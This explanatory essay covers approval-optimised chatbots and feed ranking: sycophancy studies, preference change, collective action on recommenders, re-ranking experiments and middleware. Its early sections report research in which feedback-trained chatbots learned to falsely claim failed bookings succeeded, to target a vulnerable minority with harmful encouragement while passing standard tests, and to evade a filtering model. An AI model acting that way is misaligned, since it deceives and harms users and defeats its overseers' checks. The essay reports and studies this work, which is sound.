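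OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong call.

The incident doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent information. It is better evidence of how such problems can go undetected. OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the launch test had the same weakness as the training.

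### Training that finds the most vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

In one setting, a user asks a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users describe a temptation such as drug use. When simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

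Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when those details did not describe them as gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

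The researchers wrote the simulated users' rating rules, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can learn through training to single out a vulnerable minority if it has some way to recognise them. A feed's ranking system usually has a much longer record of each user than these chatbots had.

### How strongly people reward flattery

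Experiments confirm that people approve of some flattery that does them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that these participants rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality.

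If a chatbot persuades a user that its answer is right, and the user is then asked whether they approve of the answer, the conversation has already influenced their response.

More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave participants one of four versions of the same chatbot to use for either discussing policy or improving their emails. Participants found the version instructed to be objective less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the openly sycophantic versions no higher than the default. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent and the most sycophantic 9 per cent.

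In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some of them with a chatbot's advice. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points, and users found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Despite its slant, the default chatbot's advice moved people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82 per cent of surveyed experts had expected it to push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models.

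These results are compatible if today's chatbots already flatter people about as much as people like, so that agreeing less would lower approval and agreeing more wouldn't raise it. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest this explanation. If it is right, optimising for approval won't increase flattery without limit. But a developer who judged by approval alone would still reject Naveed and Fain's objective version, which was the most accurate under pressure.

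The ratings that developers train on show only a weak general preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. The "gap" below is the share of choices in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

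| Collection | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people often choose it when the user is right. The last column is more worrying, because real users on an open website strongly preferred answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals or relationships, while raters in a project about diverse values slightly preferred the opposite. The same kind of training could therefore make a chatbot more or less sycophantic depending on whose ratings it uses.

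Shapira and colleagues found similar variation between questions. They tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user had stated a mistaken claim. For 30 to 40 per cent of these questions, answers that agreed with the claim scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Choosing the best-scoring of many answers increased agreement with the mistaken claim on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The average bias can therefore be small even when the effect on particular subjects is large.

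### Which version of a user should judge

Even perfectly sincere approval can mislead an operator if its system changes what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present judgement but turns him into a believer, who gives each further one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps scores

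$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the user has one of two sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing. If the user's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than the best the system could achieve without it, changing the user is the best strategy for a system that plans far enough ahead.

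Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but a system that does this will always choose clickbait, which pleases people at first and then makes them distrust their recommendations. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this, but no planning horizon is safe against both clickbait and the harm to Bob.

The operator could instead change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a serious cost to each.

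| Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| The user's at the start | Can trap people in views they would have outgrown |
| The preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
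| The user's at each moment, if the system leaves preferences as they would have been | May permit little except doing nothing |
| The user's now, looking one step ahead | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the user away from it |
| Every version the user could become, with a veto for any that would prefer no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

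Optimising for the user's original preferences fails in two ways, although it is probably the most appealing of these rules. If Bob is already a believer when he joins, the system will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that optimised for his original wish would persuade him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would by then rate every day at −10.

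The mathematics provides no way to distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers for Bob would be the same if he disliked painting at first and came to love it, and in that case most people would approve of what the system did. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Testing the remedies

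OpenAI said in its first statement after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users later gives them time to regret something. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what users might regret. They analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that those that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

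The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had occurred. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and later regretting it, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Asking users again later can therefore reveal that they regret sending a message, but it will miss a false belief that they still hold, even after a year.

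Combining approval with other signals helps only if the other signals keep enough weight. OpenAI's primary signal worked until new signals weakened its influence. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their training data, but the chatbot still learned much of the harmful behaviour even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes in 20 per cent of its answers before training, and agreeing earns exactly 1 point more than correcting the user. In their model, training at strength 1 raises that share to 40 per cent, and training at strength 3 raises it to 83 per cent. A penalty of 1 point would keep it at 20 per cent in both cases. But the developer needs software that reliably detects such agreement,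 and training may lead the chatbot to exploit that software's mistakes. A feed operator could penalise quizzes in the same way, but it would first have to decide that quizzes are bad for people who say they like them.

To limit changes in preferences, an operator first has to measure them. It could randomly assign some users to a chronological feed for a year, then ask them and everyone else to rate the same set of posts. If users of the ranked feed rated conspiracy theories higher than the others did, the ranking would be the likely cause. The operator would still have to decide which changes to prevent, since a limit on all of them would also stop people from developing an interest in painting. It could ask users in advance which changes they would welcome, but that again raises the problem of whether to trust their original preferences.

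Auditors from outside the feedback loop have an advantage because the system has not been optimised for their approval. Cheng and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In cases where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, language models' answers supported the writer 51 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions are more biased towards agreement than people who rate answers to someone else's, but they have not tested this.

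Auditors also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though its expert testers had noticed something wrong with it. The company has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when users' ratings look good.

If developers train on the auditors' judgements, those judgements become part of the target. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer people away from booking at all, which the second model was worse at detecting. Developers would therefore need to keep some auditors' judgements out of training.

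An audit of randomly chosen conversations, like a random panel, can also miss harm to a small group of vulnerable users. Auditors would do better to sample more conversations from users who seem isolated or dependent, but they would then be reading the private conversations of the people whom exposure could hurt most.

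## Changing a feed without the operator's consent

Surveys, panels, controls and outside audits change a feed only if the operator acts on them. Users who don't want to wait can coordinate their behaviour so that the operator's models learn something different, or install software that rearranges the feed after the operator has ranked it.

### Teaching the model together

Ranking models learn from what users do, so people who agree to act in a certain way can influence what the models predict. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Some people share a screenshot of a harmful post instead of the post itself, so that the system doesn't count the share in the post's favour.

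*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models such efforts mathematically. A company trains a model on data from many people, and a fraction $\alpha$ of them form a collective. Each member adds an agreed signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting mark in a CV, and attaches the label the collective wants the model to learn, such as "programmer". The collective succeeds if the trained model gives that label to people who use the signal.

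How large the collective has to be depends on how rare the signal is. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of related research, gives the bound for a company that learns the best possible classifier from its data:

$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \, \xi$

Here $S(\alpha)$ is the probability of success for a randomly chosen person who adds the signal, and $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already contains it. The bound holds because the best classifier predicts the majority label, so the collective fails only where ordinary examples of the signal outnumber its own. Ordinary examples with the signal make up $(1-\alpha)\xi$ of all the data, and the collective's make up $\alpha$. Even if every such ordinary example has the wrong label, each can cancel only one of the collective's, so the collective loses at most a share $(1-\alpha)\xi/\alpha$ of its cases.

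| Share of people taking part | Guaranteed success if 0.1% of ordinary data has the signal | Guaranteed success if 30% has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
| 0.2% | 50% | none |
| 1% | 90% | none |
| 25% | 99.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 70% |

A tiny group can therefore teach a model about something rare, but changing what the model has learned about something common may take a large part of the population.

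Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each CV with skills. Members of the collective achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred CVs when they could change both the CV and its tags, and a few hundred when they could change only the CV. The collective needed fewer people when the company trained its model better.

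### Fans and playlists

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applies the idea to music. In its scenario, fans want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan adds the song to one playlist and changes nothing else. The service trains a model on everyone's playlists and uses it to suggest the next songs for a playlist.

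The song's position in the playlist matters a great deal. The service recommends only the songs that fit best, so a song that ranks just below the cutoff gains nothing, and fans do better to concentrate on places where they can lift it above the cutoff. In one strategy, each fan finds the least popular song in the playlist and puts the new song right after it. Few other playlists contain the rare song, so a single example may be enough for the model to learn what follows it.

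Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated this with a model that the streaming service Deezer has used for all its users, trained on a million Spotify playlists. They measured amplification by dividing the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song by the share of playlists to which fans added it.

| Share of playlists that fans control | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Playlists that get the song, after the rarest song |
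|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist had almost no effect. Larger groups did better when they pooled their playlists, found the most popular songs in them and placed the new song just before those.

Fans would need to know which songs are rare, and the service doesn't publish that. But when Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used play counts copied from Spotify's website instead, a group with 1 per cent of playlists still got over 85 per cent of the effect. Other listeners lost little, since even for groups with more than 3 per cent of playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the song's new recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted.

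No real fans took part, and the simulated service did not defend itself. A real service would have reason to, because one person with thousands of playlists could use the same method for profit, as could fans of an artist who is already famous. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups acting at once, which is closer to conditions on a real platform, where many artists have fans.

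### Why the objective stays the same

The fans got their song recommended, but they didn't change what the service optimised for. In X's value function, coordinated users can change the predictions $p_k$ but not the weights $w_k$, which the operator sets rather than having a model learn them from behaviour.

In the earlier example, the provocation scored 0.435 under X's old weights and the photograph scored 0.345. Suppose photography fans agree to reply to good photographs until the model raises the predicted chance of a reply from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The photograph then scores about 0.44 and ranks first. The fans have achieved this by producing more of what the formula already rewarded. A reply is still worth 27 likes, and the next provocation will score as well as the last one did.

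*Can Users Fix Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It analyses campaigns in which users with mainstream tastes deliberately engage with content that they think the system suppresses. Under certain conditions, this improves recommendations for the minority who want that content, without making anyone's worse. It also benefits a platform that wants to maximise engagement, because the campaign consists of extra engagement. In a test with data from Goodreads, a site for readers, a simulated campaign for ten little-known books considerably improved recommendations for people likely to enjoy those books and barely affected the model's overall accuracy.

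In principle, users could agree to like, answer and watch only what they approve of on reflection. Engagement would then measure their considered preferences, and the operator's formula would serve those preferences without any change to its weights. But likes and watches are among the most common signals a platform has, so a small group might not change what the ranking model learns from them. Members would also have to resist every post that hooks them, which people in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can't do.

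The operator also decides how the platform responds to a prediction. *Performative Prediction* shows that a collective's average gain is at least $S(\alpha)\beta$, where $\beta$ is the value of the promotion the platform gives in response to a favourable prediction. If the operator stops promoting what the collective has learned to imitate, $\beta$ falls to zero and so does the guaranteed gain. X did something like this when it introduced labels for posts that fish for replies.

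### What outside re-ranking needs

Software on the user's own computer can reorder a feed, whatever weights the operator used to rank it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension, a small program that can change web pages as they load. When the user opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends, has them scored, and reorders them before the page shows them.

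- **The candidate pool.** The re-ranker can promote only posts that it has. Moving posts down is easy, but moving good posts up requires the platform to have sent some.
- **Control of the display.** The extension has to understand the platform's data and insert posts with working buttons. The operator can break it by changing the site.
- **Fast, cheap scoring.** Users won't wait long for a feed to open, and somebody has to pay for the models that judge the posts.
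- **Mobile access.** Browser extensions work on computers, but people mostly use social media in phone apps, which extensions can't reach.
- **Privacy.** The software sees everything in the feed, including what friends have shared with only a few people. An extension that can reorder posts can also rewrite them, so users have to trust whoever runs it.

The most serious limit on whether re-ranking can replace engagement is that a re-ranker can only choose from the posts the platform sends. X's system considers a few thousand posts and sends a few dozen. Suppose it sends the 40 posts it predicts will be most engaging out of 3,000, and a re-ranker picks the ten best of those by some measure of quality. If quality follows a bell curve and is unrelated to engagement, and the re-ranker measures it perfectly, those ten will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for all 3,000. The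 best ten of all 3,000 would average about 3 standard deviations above it. The gap is even larger if engaging posts tend to be worse.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the extension could get more posts by loading further pages of the feed in the background, following a list of public accounts that tend to post suitable things, or borrowing posts from other people's feeds. Loading more pages reaches posts further down the operator's ranking, but none outside it. The other two methods can find posts outside that ranking, but some may mean little to the user, and borrowed posts can expose private information.

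### Ten days on X

The same team used an extension to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report the study in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the ten-day experiment. The extension only observed for the first three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the remaining seven.

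A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the average feed. One treatment group saw such posts much lower in the feed, and another saw more of them. X had not given the researchers access to its pool of posts, so they took the extra posts from other participants' feeds. Scoring the posts added about three seconds to the loading time when a feed first opened.

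People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more of them rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but not when asked again afterwards. About three-quarters noticed no change in their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

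The experiment found no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to rule one out. People in the group that saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group. This relative drop of 16 per cent could be chance in a study of this size, but an operator that can detect a 0.03 per cent change in sessions would want to know whether it is real.

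### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers invited proposals for better ranking algorithms, chose three with help from a panel of judges, and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 American users, all with a browser extension, to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' ordinary ranking.

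- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with others on such subjects that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
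- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests.

*Diverse Approval* comes closest to the rule behind Community Notes, but it uses a model to predict what each side would approve of instead of having people vote.

The table shows the average effect of all five algorithms together.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
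| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people in general | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of good experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |

The reduction in hostility is small. The hostility index was one of ten main outcomes and was significant at the 5 per cent level. At least one of ten independent outcomes would reach that level by chance about 40 per cent of the time. Questions that the extension placed in the feed showed no effect, unlike those in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. However, all five algorithms moved the index in the same direction, and two of them, *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, had significant effects individually. The consistency across algorithms, these two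 effects and the earlier experiment together make a modest real effect likely.

The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such an algorithm. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, points out that the extension didn't change feeds on people's phones. If everyone's feed changed, users who became less hostile would also share less hostile posts, and creators would have a reason to write differently. These predictions are plausible, but an experiment that changes scattered individuals' feeds can't test them.

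The results on time spent are more surprising, because it went up on X while going down on Facebook and Reddit. If X's ranking already held people's attention as well as any ranking could, outsiders who rearranged it for another purpose should have reduced the time people spent there. The researchers don't know why it increased.

These algorithms served goals that the researchers had chosen. Participants never said that they wanted more news or less outrage, and on average they reported slightly worse experiences. The decline was clearest with *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, at 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations, even though *Add News* was among the best algorithms for reducing hostility. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant, and that some of the new posts may have replaced ones that people valued. An operator that ranked by what users say they want might well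 reject *Add News*. The best argument for keeping it would be that hostility between parties also harms people who never see the feed.

### Ranking by the user's own values

The same technology can serve goals that users set. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which gives users a slider for each of 19 values, tested this with people's own X feeds. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Its ratings were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were.

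In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and were asked which contained more of that value. They were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders and then tried to recognise the resulting feeds. They succeeded 73 per cent of the time when they had moved one slider and about 62 per cent when they had moved several.

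The new feeds put any two posts in the same order as X's feed about 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. X's ranking favoured posts about pleasure and excitement, while the participants' settings tended to raise posts about caring for others. Those settings also broadly matched the participants' answers to the questionnaire.

These experiments show that people can tell what their settings have done, but each person took part in only one session, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the new feed after a week. People's slider settings may also reflect what they admire more than what they want to read, as with Khambatta and colleagues' "ideal" articles.

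The operator also still determined which posts could be ranked. The extension collected up to about 270 posts from each person's For You feed, all of which X had already selected, largely for predicted engagement. A user who asked for humility got the posts in that set that expressed it most, and if none did, the slider had nothing to promote. When two posts tied, the software kept X's order.

### Ranking by written intentions

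*Bonsai* avoids most of this problem because it gathers posts directly from Bluesky. A user describes the feed she wants in ordinary language. A language model turns her description into a list of sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and other people's feeds, and a list of things to include or avoid. She can edit both lists. The system collects up to 100 recent posts from each source. The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against her wishes and drops those that score zero. Finally, she decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

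Fifteen people used *Bonsai* for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with users' instructions and judged that 70 per cent of the posts were relevant and 7 per cent should have been excluded. One participant was glad to be able to like, reply to or repost something without worrying about how that would change the feed.

Building a feed took work, however. Four participants worked hard to improve their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with the first version and made few changes. The remaining six were disappointed at first and either gave up on that feed or built another. One of them had asked for posts from people nearby, which the system couldn't supply because it had no location data. Nearly all participants were academics and all were already active on Bluesky, so a more typical group would probably have given up sooner.

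Some people also found it hard to put their wishes into words, or felt uneasy about doing so. One participant thought ordinary feeds create echo chambers anyway, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules."

### Why Bluesky can do this

Bluesky allows outside rankers to do several things that browser extensions struggle to do. It runs on the AT Protocol, an open system that makes public posts available to outside software. Anyone can set up a server that chooses and orders posts by any rule. When a user opens the resulting feed, Bluesky gets the list from the server, fetches the posts and shows them in its ordinary app. The outside ranker therefore starts from the public posts instead of the operator's selection, and it works on phones as well as computers.

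People without programming skills can use tools such as SkyFeed and Graze to build feeds from keywords, lists and filters. A participant who knew such tools said a feed like the one *Bonsai* made in five minutes would have taken hours to build with them. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of free ranking tools for Bluesky and related apps.

Even on Bluesky, many people use only the default feeds. Of the fifteen people in the *Bonsai* study, five used custom feeds before it began, while nine used only the chronological feed of accounts they follow. The study recruited regular users with an interest in feeds, so custom feeds may well be less common among all users. Bluesky is also a small network, and being able to rank posts there does not help someone whose friends are on Instagram.

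Whoever runs a custom feed has to pay for it. A simple keyword feed costs little, but language models make personal feeds expensive. If a *Bonsai* user chooses 20 sources, the model may have to judge 2,000 posts before she sees anything, and *Bonsai* checks for new posts every half hour. *Bonsai* ran on computing credits that its developers' university happened to have. Google's Jigsaw unit paid part of the cost of two algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Such support can fund an experiment, but serving millions of users would require a steadier source of money.

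Sliders could take much less computing than written instructions. A post's score for a quality such as humility is the same for everyone, so a service could calculate it once and then apply each user's weights with a little arithmetic. A score based on one person's written instructions is useful only to that person.

### The middleware proposal

Large platforms have no obvious reason to copy Bluesky, and some scholars have proposed making them open their feeds to outside services. A Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama put forward the best-known version in 2020. Platforms would let independent companies and non-profits, called middleware providers, filter, label or rank posts for users who chose them. Someone could keep her Facebook account and friends but have a newspaper, a church or a university order her feed. The group's main worry was political. It thought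 no private company should have so much control over what citizens read, and that giving it to the government would be worse.

Middleware would let outside providers rank the feed with their own weights and objective, provided that the platform gave them a broad pool of candidate posts. If the platform passed on only the posts it would have shown anyway, the providers would be in the same position as a browser extension.

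Privacy is probably the hardest objection to answer. A user can agree to share her own data with a provider, but her feed also contains posts by friends who haven't agreed. The standard warning is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million people through a Facebook quiz app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, and most of the 87 million were their friends.

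One way to protect private posts is to give providers only public ones, as on Bluesky. This works well for a network like X but badly for one where people mostly write to friends. Another is to run the provider's ranking program on the platform or the user's phone, so that private posts never reach the provider. The program would have to be small enough to run there, and someone would have to check that it didn't send data back. Legal limits on what providers may keep would help in either case if they were enforced.

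Critics also fear that if people choose their own rankers, partisans may choose partisan ones, and citizens may end up with even fewer facts in common. The Twitter audit gives this fear some support, since a feed based on users' answers showed them fewer posts from the other side. Defenders can reply that engagement ranking already gives everyone a different feed, and that most of the outside algorithms tested so far were designed to reduce hostility and seem to have done so slightly. But the researchers assigned these algorithms at random, and in a market the people who chose a calming ranker would probably be the ones who needed it least.

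*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests, as a compromise, limiting how far users can push a value in the feeds they control away from its usual level in the population. People could then turn down views they dislike but not silence them. A regulator or platform could put a similar limit on middleware, though whoever set it would regain some of the power that middleware was supposed to disperse.

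Middleware providers would also need funding. Supporters have suggested that platforms share their advertising revenue with providers, while others expect users to pay a subscription. A provider paid from advertising would earn more when people scrolled for longer, so it would have the same incentive as operators to rank by engagement. Subscriptions avoid this but would limit the service to people who care enough about their feeds to pay, and most users don't use even the free controls.

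### Zuckerman v. Meta

Without a law that requires access, outsiders build their tools at their own legal risk. Louis Barclay, a British developer, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which automatically unfollowed all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. Users kept their friends, but their news feeds became nearly empty. In 2021 Facebook threatened Barclay with legal action and banned him from its platforms, and he withdrew the tool.

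Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version of a tool for emptying one's own feed and study its effects on users. In May 2024, with lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute, he asked a federal court in California to rule in advance that Meta could not hold him liable. His main argument relied on Section 230, the American law best known for protecting platforms from liability for what their users post. Another part of that law protects people who provide "the technical means to restrict access" to material that users find objectionable. Zuckerman argued that this part covered his tool.

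In November 2024 the court dismissed the case as premature because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool. It did not decide whether Section 230 would protect him, and it left him free to sue again. Developers may therefore have to finish a tool and risk a lawsuit before a court rules on whether it is legal.

A ruling for Zuckerman would have helped some tools more than others. The clause concerns restricting access, which describes unfollowing and hiding well but fits less well with a re-ranker that moves posts up or brings in new ones, as *Add News* did. The ruling also would not have required Meta to share its candidate pool or keep its website compatible with extensions.

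## Why operators keep engagement in the objective

An operator that wanted to put its users' preferences first could change its value function without waiting for browser extensions, middleware or a court ruling. Many operators have instead added users' answers to a formula still based mainly on engagement. The main reason is money. Engagement ranking keeps people scrolling and brings them back, and most large operators earn their income from the advertisements people see while they scroll.

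### From ranking to revenue

An operator's daily advertising revenue is roughly

$R = N \times m \times a \times c$

where $N$ is the number of people who use the platform that day, $m$ is the average number of minutes they spend, $a$ is the number of advertisements they see per minute, and $c$ is the average price of one advertisement. Suppose 100 million people each spend 30 minutes a day on a platform and see one advertisement a minute, and advertisers pay half a cent for each. The operator earns $15 million a day. If a new ranking cuts the time people spend by 20 per cent, the operator loses $3 million of that. It could win some back by showing more advertisements per minute, though users would like the feed less, and advertisers might pay more for each slot once there are fewer of them.

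Cunningham reports that in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1 to 9 per cent more daily users in the long run than chronological feeds, and 10 to 99 per cent more time spent. He thinks company leaders care most about the number of users. Most publicly traded operators publish this number every quarter as their only non-financial figure, and he knows of none that publishes total engagement.

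Engagement is also easier to target than quality, because predicting a click is a well-defined problem that engineers know how to solve, while judging quality is open-ended. An operator that ranks by engagement doesn't have to defend a view of what is good, either. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for using people to choose its "trending" topics, and the company then shut down many projects that relied on human judgement. By 2020, according to Cunningham, Facebook was telling its feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk only about users' preferences.

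### What operators lose with a chronological feed

Operators have measured the value of their ranking by giving some users a feed ordered mainly by time. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results below, and *Bonsai* gives the date of the Twitter measurement.

| Platform | Measure | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent after 10 days | −3%, and still falling |
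| Facebook, 2020 | Average time spent over three months | −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Average time spent over three months | −10% |
| Twitter, November 2021 | Posts seen per day | About −38% |

The Twitter figure comes from a holdout that began in 2016 and covered 1 per cent of users. All four results describe feeds that consisted largely of posts from accounts people followed, but much of what people see today comes from elsewhere. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of what users see on Instagram's Reels is from accounts they don't follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts would replace most of that content and reorder the rest.

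The results also don't show what platforms would lose by replacing engagement with users' preferences. The chronological feeds dropped nearly all personal predictions, including useful ones that had nothing to do with engagement. By 2020, for example, Facebook's ordinary feed used predicted answers to "was this post worth your time?", so the 20 per cent loss includes the effect of removing those predictions. Arcamona and colleagues say that before Instagram ranked its feed, people missed 70 per cent of the posts in it, including almost half of those from their close connections. That is a good reason to rank posts, but ranking by what users say they want would also address the problem.

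Some of the chronological feeds also protected users less from bad posts. Facebook's 2018 version kept its rules about quality and variety, but in the 2020 experiments the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw "marginally abusive" tweets at a rate about 8 per cent higher than other users. A feed ranked by survey answers could keep the personal predictions and the quality rules, so it would probably lose less than these feeds did, though none of these experiments measured the difference.

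In another respect, the figures may be too low. Each experiment changed the feeds of a small group, while everyone else kept the ordinary ranking and posted as before. If a whole platform switched, people who visited less would also post and reply less, which would give their friends fewer reasons to visit. Cunningham expects the total loss to be larger for this reason.

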